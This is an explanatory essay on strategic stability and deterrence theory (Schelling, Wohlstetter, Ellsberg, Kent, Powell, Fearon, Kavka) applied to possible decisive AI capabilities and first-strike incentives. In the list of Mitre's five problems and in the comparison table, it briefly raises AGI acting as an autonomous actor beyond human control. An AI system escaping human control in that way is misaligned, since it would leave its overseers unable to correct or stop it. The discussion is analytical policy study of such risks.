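# Strategic stability and first-mover advantage in offensive AI capabilities

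## The question and the terms it needs

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for the means to do so. The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where stability depended on retaliation. States had good reason not to attack an enemy that could survive the attack and hit back. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has reopened the subject because it might give one state a decisive capability. A capability is decisive if its first use, meaning its first harmful use against a rival, could leave the victim unable to resist or to retaliate effectively. A threat to retaliate would not deter a state with such a capability, because that state would not expect the victim to carry it out.

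The United States, Britain, France and Russia, for example, all rely on their missile submarines being hard to find at sea. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a hypothetical in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, detection science would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that submarine's working life. One way this could happen is through high-temperature superconductors, which would make very sensitive magnetic sensors practical in the field, but the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough in that area.

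Suppose, though, that one state builds such sensors and its rival finds out. The rival must now consider whether its submarines would survive the first hour of a war. It could put more weapons on alert, let commanders fire on warning, or attack the sensor network while it still can. The first state, which may have wanted the sensors only as a precaution, sees these preparations and must consider whether the rival is about to launch. The pressure to strike first can build even if neither state wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling called this process the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

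### Deterrence, and what a disarming strike takes away

A defender can discourage an attack in two ways, a distinction that *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces to Glenn Snyder's work of 1961. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to retaliate with harm that far outweighs anything the attacker could gain. In deterrence by denial, the defender makes the attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by hiding the target, hardening it or keeping spares.

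A simple inequality shows where each of these acts. Let *V* be what the attacker gains from success and *p* the chance of success. Let *c* be the cost of mounting the attack, *R* the damage that retaliation would do, and *q* the chance that retaliation comes. Let *W* be what the attacker expects if it holds back. Attacking then looks better than waiting when

*pV − c − qR > W*

Denial lowers *p*. Punishment works through *qR*, and *q* depends on the victim still having weapons, knowing who attacked, and being willing to respond. A second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker, meets the first condition. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to destroy or disable those forces and so push *q* towards zero.

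A victim may be unwilling to retaliate even when its weapons survive. The *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies raises the possibility that an attacker using only non-nuclear means might expect its victim to hesitate before answering with nuclear weapons, even after serious damage to the victim's nuclear forces. Denial can also fail. The political scientist Karl Mueller writes in a chapter of a RAND collection, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, that denial works only if attacking requires some sacrifice. Where *c* is close to zero and no punishment follows, a state loses little by trying even when success is very unlikely, and *c* is that low for some ways of attacking AI projects.

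Proportionate reprisal is retaliation scaled to the harm suffered, in the same domain or in another. It suits limited harm. For example, a state that hacks a rival's port and shuts it down can expect to lose the use of a port itself. The threat is less reliable for AI because, as Mueller notes, a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept an exchange that damages both sides' AI facilities. It is also poorly suited to a decisive first use, because the harm is the loss of the contest and the victim may have no means left to inflict anything comparable.

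### Crises, arms races and the two kinds of anticipatory attack

Governments use the phrase "strategic stability" loosely. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) reports that the American negotiator Edward Warner distinguished three senses. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force, a broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is a world of generally peaceful relations. Acton argues for a still narrower definition, under which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. An arms race is stable if neither side has a reason to enlarge or improve its forces out of fear that the other would gain a meaningful advantage by using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis.

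Acton treats these as one phenomenon that occurs over different timescales. A state that doubts its forces would survive can act within hours, as the United States did in August 1978 when it raised the alert at five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. It can act over months, as the Soviet Union did in 1962 when Nikita Khrushchev decided to send existing missiles to Cuba, partly because of news that Washington had studied a first-strike plan the previous summer. Or it can spend years building mobile missiles and submarines. The definition also applies fairly well to AI if "a decisive capability" replaces "nuclear weapons".

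Strategists have long objected that wars start over politics and that the idea of stability overstates the importance of military hardware. Acton accepts that fear of being struck first is only one cause of war. The technical vulnerability of forces is only part of how that fear leads to war, along with bad advice, poor communication and misperception. States have not always wanted stability, either. The historian Francis Gavin notes in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that the United States pursued both nuclear stability and nuclear coercion, although the two goals conflict. A state that expects to lead in AI may also be tempted to pursue both.

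RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006) divides attacks made out of fear into two kinds by motive. In a preemptive attack, a state believes its rival is about to strike and prefers to strike first. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example. In a preventive attack, a state sees no imminent attack but expects its rival to become more dangerous and prefers to fight sooner, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. International law tolerates truly preemptive attacks as self-defence and usually forbids preventive ones.

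Both motives come from a low *W* in the inequality, which means that waiting looks bad to the state. RAND identifies two variables that determine how bad it looks: how certain the state is that the enemy will attack, and the first-strike advantage, which is the difference between how the state fares if it strikes first and how it fares if the enemy strikes first at a moment the enemy chooses. Adverse political consequences also matter. Because of them, Israel decided not to preempt Egypt in October 1973, despite a considerable military advantage in doing so.

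Writing on AI often blurs these terms. Pruet and colleagues describe how a state permanently behind in AI might "preemptively hobble" the leader's capability. In the older usage, that attack would be preventive, because the weaker state fears what the leader will become. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for AI. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime, also relies on the threat of preventive attack, since states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects involved.

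### Being first to acquire and being first to use

"First-mover advantage" can mean two different things. First acquisition means getting a capability before rivals do, whether or not anyone uses it. First use means deploying it to do harm. Leading in one does not necessarily bring an advantage in the other.

The United States first tested a nuclear weapon in 1945, sixty-one years before North Korea, and still has thousands more warheads. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, observes that neither advantage makes it easier to invade North Korea and remove its government, as long as the North keeps a reasonable second-strike capability. Having more warheads has not given the United States much power to coerce the North either.

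In the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt, by contrast, the advantage came almost wholly from using air power first. Both countries already had modern air forces, and neither had beaten the other to inventing the bomber. The side whose aircraft took off first had the advantage because aircraft parked in the open are easy to destroy.

The two coincide only under fairly demanding conditions. The capability has to be decisive, the leader has to trust it without a full rehearsal, and the lead has to last long enough to build, deploy and use it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the RAND collection, expect the major powers to reach AI milestones too close together for any of them to gain such a lead. Mueller adds that China's leaders might be content to follow quickly, letting American firms pioneer the technology and then making better use of the results.

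Each kind of advantage needs a different remedy. Remedies for an advantage in acquiring a capability first include export controls, protection against espionage, or agreements to slow development and allow outside monitoring. If the advantage comes from using a capability first, states can disperse their forces, build backup communications and give leaders more time to decide. The wrong remedy can do harm. For example, a state that responds to a vulnerable command network by racing to develop better AI leaves the network vulnerable and gives its rival a motive for preventive attack.

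A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all rivals. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argued that a single AI project might pull so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. This is more likely if machine intelligence passes quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, since a slow transition would give competitors time to catch up. The term describes a position, and an actor in that position might never need to strike. A decisive capability is narrower, because it might defeat one rival but be useless against another that keeps its weapons somewhere else.

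### "Wonder weapons" and the candidates for the title

Much of the present debate takes its vocabulary from a paper that Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, published in February 2025. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, summarised the argument for a US Senate subcommittee the following month. The five problems are these:

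1. Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon and with it a large first-mover advantage.
2. Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power gradually, through economies and armed forces as a whole.
3. Empowered nonexperts: it might coach people without training through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
4. Artificial entities: it might act with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor, possibly one beyond human control.
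5. Instability: the race itself might bring on a conflict, whatever the technology turns out to do.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back by the same means. The example assumes both that one state gets the weapon well before any other and that using it prevents a reply, but either could be true without the other. Under the second problem, Mitre cites research on military innovation which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than being first to the breakthrough, a reason to doubt the importance of getting the weapon first. Under the fifth, beliefs about who is ahead can matter as much as who is actually ahead. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk by Mitre, includes a warning that progress on one problem could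 make another worse.

Five capabilities come up repeatedly as candidates for a decisive first use.

A disarming strike aided by AI would use better sensors and faster analysis to find submarines, mobile missiles and command posts, then destroy them or cut them off. This is the candidate closest to classical nuclear theory. Fearon considers it unlikely to succeed against a state whose nuclear forces are well arranged.

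The term "large-scale cyberattack" covers both Mitre's splendid strike and wider attacks on power, finance and military communications. Fearon notes that disabling a rival's command system would be temporary, so an attacker wanting a permanent result would have to follow up with physical force or overthrow the government.

Engineered pathogens could kill on a vast scale, but they are hard to confine to a target. Any state that released one would have to protect its own people from it, and Fearon thinks human genetic variation may make narrowly targeted agents hard to design. An outbreak could also begin without an attack. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants, using a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus started a pandemic.

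Broken encryption has become a more immediate concern. On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though without "an immediate and widespread threat" to them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Robert McMillan and Lara Seligman wrote in *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* (Hindustan Times) that the nature and importance of the findings remained unclear. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, also warned that adversaries are already collecting data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

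Superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, differs from the other candidates because it would be more a source of weapons than a weapon. Mueller sorts the powers that enthusiasts expect from advanced AI into four groups, only some of which would require a state to strike first: irresistible offensive force, defences that make a state invulnerable even to nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

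The candidates differ in ways that bear directly on deterrence.

| Candidate | Speed of effect | Can the victim tell who did it? | Is the attacker exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided disarming strike | Minutes to hours | Almost certainly | Yes, to any weapon that survives |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Seconds to days, often after months of preparation | Often uncertain, at least at first | Yes, if its own networks share the weakness |
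| Engineered pathogen | Days to months | Uncertain; it may pass for an accident or a natural outbreak | Yes, unless it can protect its own population |
| Broken encryption | Slow and covert | The victim may not know it has happened | Yes, while it relies on the same codes |
| Superintelligence | Disputed: abrupt or gradual | Depends on the means it is used to create | Yes, if it cannot control the system |

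A missile attack on submarine bases has an obvious perpetrator, so the victim knows whom to punish. But a state can harm its rival by reading its messages for years without ever giving it an occasion to retaliate, so the rival has to rely mostly on denial, in the form of better encryption. With pathogens, the attacker's own exposure provides some of the restraint, regardless of what the victim threatens.

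For superintelligence, the pace at which AI's benefits arrive matters most. In Pruet and colleagues' comparison, a state that is behind has little to gain by attacking the leader's projects if the benefits arrive gradually. But if a small lead abruptly becomes decisive, the state that is behind may prefer the damage of an attack now to the position it would face later.

Nobody has yet observed a decisive first use of AI, so all the evidence on whether retaliation could deter one is indirect. Researchers use deterrence theory and formal models of the AI race to work out what rivals would do under stated assumptions, and technical assessments to judge whether a disarming strike could work. Historical cases and observed cyber operations show how states have behaved with weapons that were mostly not decisive. Games and experiments place people, and sometimes AI models, in hypothetical crises.

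## The theory of surprise attack

Schelling's chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) began as a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). It opens with a homeowner who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, yet one of them may still shoot. The burglar may expect the homeowner to fire, or may suspect that the homeowner expects the burglar to fire, and so on. Schelling wanted to know whether this can happen to two people who reason well, or only to people who panic.

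### Whether fear of fear can compound

Suppose each side has a small temptation to strike first, too small to act on. Each allows for the other's temptation, then for the other's suspicion of its own temptation, and the danger seems to grow with each round. Schelling first tried to model this by giving every layer of suspicion its own probability and combining them. That failed because the model had no way to derive one layer's probability from the layer before it, so each had to be guessed separately.

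Schelling then built a game in which two states choose whether to attack or wait. Peace is worth 1 to each, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A state that attacks by surprise gets 0.5, and its victim gets −0.5. Peace is therefore the best outcome for both, and Schelling assumes that states that see this will choose it. Each state is afraid because there is a known probability that the other will attack even when it should not, because of irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war.

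If that probability is 0.2 for each state, a state can expect 0.64 when both choose to wait but only 0.4 if it attacks a rival that has chosen to wait, so both wait. If the probability is 0.8, the figures become 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. The decision changes at 0.5. Below that level, the risk makes both states worse off but doesn't change either state's decision, so neither gives the other more reason to fear an attack. If the risk from even one state is above 0.5, its rival attacks to protect itself, and the first state attacks because it can predict this.

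The result is all or nothing, even if the states move in turn. Each state's fear of the other's fear adds nothing to the danger unless the original danger was already large enough to justify an attack. Some models of the AI race have similar thresholds. In *Racing to Ruin*, for example, disaster is certain when competing firms' confidence in each other's rationality is low enough.

This answer is more reassuring than the burglar example suggests, but it depends on calm players who know the risks exactly. Schelling found that the spiral returns when fear makes a player more likely to attack without clearly deciding to. A nervous homeowner is more likely to fire, which makes the burglar more nervous, which frightens the homeowner further. A government that decides by vote can behave similarly if its members have different thresholds for war and the majority depends partly on who is present.

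Warning systems can produce the spiral even among calm and rational leaders. A radar crew may mistake a bomber for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a bomber and retaliate when no one has attacked. On a fixed budget, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. A state that grows more worried about surprise will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and also accepts weaker evidence. The danger may settle at a higher level or keep rising, depending on how strongly each state reacts to the other.

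Both sides would be better off if both were slower to react. Schelling calculated that if the two sides were equally likely to launch a deliberate attack and had to have identical warning systems, their best bargain would be to have none, provided that each still valued peace more than a successful surprise attack. The bargain would be hard to enforce because, although a state can count its rival's radars, it cannot see how long a commander would wait to be sure an attack was real.

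Schelling therefore preferred changes that the other side could observe. A state can make its own forces visibly less capable of surprise attack, or help pay for a better warning system for the other side. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and if one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

### Owning weapons and being able to retaliate

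Many writers in the 1950s thought that nuclear weapons on both sides had made general war nearly impossible. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, argued that they had confused the ability to strike first with the ability to strike back after an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if Russia had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would first have to survive the attack. Even if the Air Force spread them over ten sites and gave them extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be around one in a million.

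A retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles:

1. It must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Its leaders must be able to decide to retaliate and to communicate the decision.
4. It must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete its mission.
5. It must get past fighters and missile defences.
6. It must destroy its targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

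Losses compound from one hurdle to the next, so if each weapon had an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle from the second to the sixth, only about a third of the original force would destroy its targets. Improving a force's chances at one hurdle can also reduce them at another. Submarines were good at surviving an attack, but an enemy could jam their communications or destroy the centres that would send the order to fire, and their small missiles had less room for decoys to confuse enemy defences. For the last hurdle, Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in a city of 900,000 if they had no shelters. The attacker would need about 60 if the city had good blast shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if the shelters were deep in rock.

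Buying more of the same weapons was a poor defense against surprise attack. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and a single missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground if it was unprotected. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

Wohlstetter thought deterrence was possible but would take continuing effort, directed at the right things. His list of hurdles is also useful for judging the candidates described earlier. Sensors that found submarines would make the second hurdle harder to clear, while a cyberattack on military communications would make the third harder and could do so without damaging a single missile.

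### A threshold for striking first

A simple example shows how vulnerability becomes a temptation. Let *F* be the cost to a state of striking first, including any retaliation it expects, and let *S* be the cost of being struck first. Let *p* be the chance, in that state's opinion, that its rival is about to strike. (In the inequality of the previous section, *p* was an attack's chance of success.) If continued peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected cost of *pS*. Striking is tempting when

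*p > F/S*

With *F* = 80 and *S* = 100, the threshold is 0.8. A leader would have to be nearly sure that an attack was coming before striking first, because doing so would save little. With *F* = 10, the threshold is 0.1, and an ambiguous radar report might be enough to trigger a strike.

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk" and gave a version in which peace can have a cost or a benefit of its own. If peace costs *N*, the threshold becomes

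*(F − N)/(S − N)*

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, used the idea to criticise a plan to put American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles could weaken deterrence, even though they appeared to strengthen it by adding to an attacker's losses. A well-planned Soviet strike would destroy most of them, so they would add little to *F* for the Soviet Union. They would add much more to *S*, because they would be very dangerous if the Americans fired them first. If *F* rises from 80 to 82 and *S* from 100 to 140, the Soviet threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.59. American leaders would also have more to gain from going first, and Soviet leaders would know it, so *p* might rise as well.

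Submarines had the opposite effect. They increased the damage the Soviet Union could expect to suffer if it attacked the United States, without making an American first strike much more effective, so the Soviet threshold moved towards 1.

The example treats *p* as a fixed number, although each side's preparations affect the other's estimate. It assumes that leaders know *F* and *S*, even though nobody can fully rehearse a first strike, and that they care only about average losses and not about the morality or politics of starting a war. It also gives them only two choices, but in a real crisis a state could put its forces on alert, disperse them, negotiate or give way. Finally, *F* depends on whether the victim would actually retaliate, which is a separate problem that the example does not address.

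In Ellsberg's view, the interaction between the two sides matters most when both have low thresholds. A false alarm might lead each state to put the chance of attack at 15 per cent. If both thresholds were 80 per cent, neither state would have a reason to strike, but if both were 10 per cent, each would have one and would know that the other did too.

### Measuring first-strike stability

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general working at RAND, turned this reasoning into a measure for comparing nuclear forces. In a memoir that RAND published in 2008, Kent explains that the usual test of deterrence seemed too easy to pass. It compared the outcome of a Soviet attack with peace, and nuclear war would always look worse. In a crisis, though, leaders might compare the losses from going first with the losses from waiting and going second, multiplied by the chance of having to go second.

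The index that Kent and David Thaler published in 1989 has one ratio for each side:

*Index = (C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)*

*C₁* is the cost of a nuclear exchange to a side that strikes first, and *C₂* is the cost if it strikes second. These are the *F* and *S* of the example, so the index is the product of the two sides' thresholds. It runs from 0, where one side could escape all cost by striking first, to 1, where neither side would gain from doing so. Two thresholds of 0.8 give an index of 0.64, and two of 0.1 give 0.01.

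Kent defined a side's cost as the share of its own people, industry and other valued assets destroyed, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's assets left standing. The 0.3 reflects a judgement that states care more about limiting damage to themselves than about inflicting it. Suppose whichever side strikes first suffers 40 per cent damage and inflicts 80 per cent. Each side's cost would then be 0.46 if it struck first and 0.98 if it struck second. The ratio of these costs is about 0.47, and the index is about 0.22.

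*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), an earlier step in the same work, applied the method to the forces of the time and found no undue instability between the superpowers. It also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more. A treaty that removed submarines without keeping a larger share of the remaining ones at sea could make a first strike more attractive. According to Kent's memoir, the team also found, but chose not to emphasise, that some cheating on arms control could be stabilising, because an attacker cannot target missiles whose location it does not know.

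Missile defence could be destabilising because a defence too weak to stop a full attack may be strong enough to stop what remains after a disarming strike. In one of Kent's hypothetical cases, each side can intercept 3,800 warheads. A Soviet first strike destroys enough American missiles on land to leave exactly 3,800 warheads for the reply, and Soviet defences stop them all. An American first strike fails, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through in return. The Soviet Union is therefore safe from missiles only if it attacks first, which Kent called "conditional survival". Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences built in competition with the other side's missiles generally erode stability.

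The index has no term for *p*. Kent deliberately left out stress, bad information and misread intentions. These belong to the wider subject of crisis stability, and Kent did not think anyone could quantify them. This omission affects one of the more surprising recommendations, that both sides should see putting forces on alert early in a crisis as stabilising. Bombers ready to take off and submarines at sea are harder to destroy, so an alert raises the index. But the rival may take the alert as preparation for an attack, which would raise *p* too. Kent preferred forces that were safe every day without a special order in a crisis.

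Some first-strike instability might help prevent smaller wars. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the chance of conventional war, because states avoid small wars that could become nuclear. Kent recognised a related tradeoff. The United States protected its allies partly by letting the Soviet Union believe that an invasion of Europe might get out of control, and perfect first-strike stability would have weakened that belief. But having fewer small wars may not justify the instability if the remaining crises are more likely to end in a decisive first use.

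### When a first-strike advantage is not enough

A crisis can be completely stable even when striking first has an advantage. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell studied games in which this happens and identified four general conditions that together guarantee stability. He concluded that the usual reasoning about crises focuses too narrowly on first-strike advantages, when stability depends on how several factors interact.

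For instance, suppose each state in the earlier example can also concede the dispute, which means losing 30 but ends the danger of attack. If striking first means losing 80, a frightened state does better to concede, even if it is certain that an attack is coming. Its rival can work this out, and so has less reason to fear a first strike. The advantage of going first still exists (a loss of 80 rather than 100), but neither side acts on it. If striking first means losing only 10, that is a smaller loss than conceding, so a frightened state no longer has reason to concede. The option to back down is therefore least useful against a decisive capability.

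In Powell's analysis, a crisis among *M* nuclear powers is completely stable if the threshold for striking is above *(M − 1)/M*. This condition is harder to meet with more powers, since the threshold must be above two-thirds for three powers and 0.8 for five. A crisis that doesn't meet the condition could still be stable.

### Shifts in power and the commitment problem

Backing down helps only if the rival will be satisfied with what it gets, and it may not be when power is shifting. Fearon set out this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. But a rising state cannot bind itself to honour today's settlement once it is strong enough to demand a better one. A declining state that foresees this may fight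 while its chances are good.

Suppose two states are dividing an income of 100 a year for two years. A war costs each of them 10, and the winner takes all the remaining income. The declining state has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 170 to it (90 per cent of 200, less the cost of the war). The most the rising state can offer this year is the whole 100. Next year, the declining state could expect only 20 from a war, so the rising state would have no reason to give it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to the declining state, so it attacks this year.

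Both states could have done better than war. If the declining state took 88 each year, it would receive 176, and the rising state would receive 24 instead of the 10 it can expect from war. The rising state would willingly sign such an agreement, but it would have a strong incentive to break it a year later. Whether war occurs depends on the size of the shift in power. If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only to 85 per cent, peace could be worth up to 175 to it, and its rival could offer it enough to prevent an attack.

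Fearon treated first-strike advantages as a commitment problem too. Both sides might want to promise not to attack, but each would be tempted to break the promise. Peace becomes impossible to sustain when moving first improves a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what they are fighting over.

Ellsberg's formula shows how decline can make a state willing to strike first at a lower perceived risk of being attacked. With *F* at 80, *S* at 100 and no loss from peace, the threshold was 0.8. If decline raises the loss from peace to 60, the threshold falls to 0.5. If it raises the loss to 80, the threshold is zero, and the state may strike even if it expects no attack from its rival, so its motive is prevention rather than preemption. Wohlstetter similarly warned that Soviet leaders who faced defeat in a smaller war, or revolt in their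 satellites, might see a surprise attack as the smaller risk.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends the reasoning about surprise attack to any technology. It considers whether some invention might devastate civilisation unless states became much better at policing and cooperation. With one type of invention, which permits a "safe first strike", a few powerful actors could each cause enormous destruction, and whoever attacked first would escape most of the consequences. Nuclear weapons might have been like this if arsenals had been much easier to find and destroy. Leaders who did not want a war could then have started one because they feared each other.

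In the example, a first strike is safe when *F* is close to zero, so that almost any suspicion exceeds the threshold. The same reasoning applies to non-nuclear weapons, and even to capabilities that are not weapons in the usual sense. However, the example is a thought experiment and cannot settle the technical question of whether AI could make *F* that small.

### What retaliation needs in order to stabilise

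In this theory, retaliation is stabilising only if enough of the victim's forces survive, and can still receive orders, to keep *F* close to *S*. Schelling notes in *The Strategy of Conflict* that schemes against surprise attack therefore try to protect weapons before people. In a Western gunfight, either man can kill the other, and the quicker one lives. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

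The victim must also know who attacked. Schelling cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that provokes a war between two others through an act whose source is uncertain. The victim would then retaliate against the wrong state, and the real attacker might go unpunished. Pathogens and cyberattacks are the candidates most open to such misattribution.

Leaders also need time to check whether a warning is false. If their forces can survive an attack, they can wait to find out, so a radar crew's mistake need not start a war. This is why Schelling, in the 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, valued survivable forces as protection against accidents, false alarms and deliberate mischief. A capability that acts in seconds, or that cuts leaders off from their own forces, removes some of that protection even if every weapon survives.

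Finally, stability requires that neither side expect a large shift in power. Survivable forces make a preventive attack more dangerous for the attacker, which may be enough to deter one if the expected shift is modest. They deter less if a state expects its rival's next capability to make its own survivable forces useless, because it then has a reason to attack while those forces still work.

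## The theory of credible reprisal

A state whose weapons survive an attack still has to decide whether to use them. Retaliation can no longer prevent the attack, may gain the victim nothing, and may provoke a second attack on whatever is left. An attacker who expects the victim to reason this way will doubt the threat, so *q*, the chance of retaliation in the first section's inequality, can be low even if every missile works.

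Game theorists call a threat credible if the state that made it would still want to carry it out when the time comes. Suppose an attack causes the victim a loss of 60, and the attacker will answer any retaliation with a further strike that raises the victim's total loss to 100. Before the attack, the victim wants its rival to be sure that it would retaliate. After the attack, the victim loses 40 less by doing nothing, so its threat is not credible.

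The political scientist Zagare (2023) criticizes classical deterrence theory for requiring leaders to be rational when an enemy is deterring them but irrational when they are deterring the enemy. Bernard Brodie, one of the theory's founders, accepted this in 1959, writing that the enemy "must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that a country devastated by nuclear weapons would not serve even its own interests by retaliating. Leaders may want revenge for its own sake, and researchers have looked for this desire in surveys, but a government can hardly base its strategy on the hope that future leaders will be angry enough to retaliate.

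### From massive retaliation to flexible response

The United States faced this problem early in the Cold War. On January 12, 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced that "massive retaliatory power" would reinforce local defences, because these could not contain the Communist powers' armies on their own. In the text that Air & Space Forces Magazine reproduces, he asked for "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost" and worried that an aggressor who could count on a purely local reply would attack wherever it had more soldiers. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a critique of the speech, notes that the country would therefore rely less on local defence.

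The policy was cheap, but its threat was hard to believe for anything short of a major war. A Soviet leader could reasonably doubt that the United States would destroy Soviet cities over a border clash, especially once Soviet weapons could reach American cities in return. Time's *The New Focus* (1954) reported ten weeks after the speech that Americans were still arguing about what Dulles had meant. In a later speech, which Time excerpted, Dulles said retaliatory power and the will to use it were each useless without the other.

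Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) was the best-known attack on the policy. According to Ferguson (2026) in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, Kissinger saw that threats of all-out nuclear war lacked credibility because the risk of catastrophe was so great. Kissinger wanted forces that could fight limited wars for limited aims, if necessary with small nuclear weapons, so that a president would have options other than surrender and general war. Critics replied that nobody knew how to keep a nuclear war limited, since the two sides might not recognise the same limits. Kissinger later gave conventional forces a larger role.

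NATO took up a version of the idea a decade later. According to its *Final Decision on MC 14/3* (1968), ministers adopted the strategy, known as flexible response, on December 12, 1967. A companion document, MC 48/3, provides for three responses depending on the size and scope of the aggression. The alliance could fight at the level the attacker had chosen (direct defence), raise the stakes in steps (deliberate escalation), or launch a general nuclear response. NATO left open when it would move from one to the next, so that an attacker could not predict the reply and plan around it.

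Smaller replies were more believable because NATO would lose less by carrying them out. But a reply that looks limited from Washington may not look limited to the people living where it happens. Macintyre's *NATO nuclear strategy and the adoption of ‘flexible response’* describes the strategy as a compromise and notes that the West Germans could hardly contemplate either a failure of deterrence or a conventional battle on their own territory. The strategy also left the original problem in place at the highest level of escalation. If the Soviet Union had been winning at every lower level, NATO would still have had to choose between defeat and a nuclear exchange that might destroy it.

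### Kavka's paradoxes and Gauthier's argument

Philosophers have asked whether a rational or decent person could sincerely make such a threat. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a "special deterrent situation", in which a nation can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people. The intention would very likely work, and the retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less. But if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Bluffing is a poor option because spies or leaks would probably expose it.

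Kavka adds a moral assumption, that when an enormous amount of harm is at stake, people should generally do whatever has the best expected consequences. Three paradoxes follow:

1. It can be right to intend something that it would be wrong to do. Forming the intention will probably prevent a disaster, at a small risk of causing another. Carrying it out would only add more deaths.
2. A rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention. Someone who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, and is set on retaliating anyway, is either ignoring morality or acting against their own judgement.
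3. Such an agent may therefore have a duty to become a worse person, for instance by going through some process of re-education until able to intend the retaliation.

The traditional objection to the first paradox is that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. Kenny used this principle to condemn nuclear deterrence. Kavka answers that the principle suits ordinary intentions, which matter mainly because they lead to acts. A deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it succeeds, the intended act never takes place.

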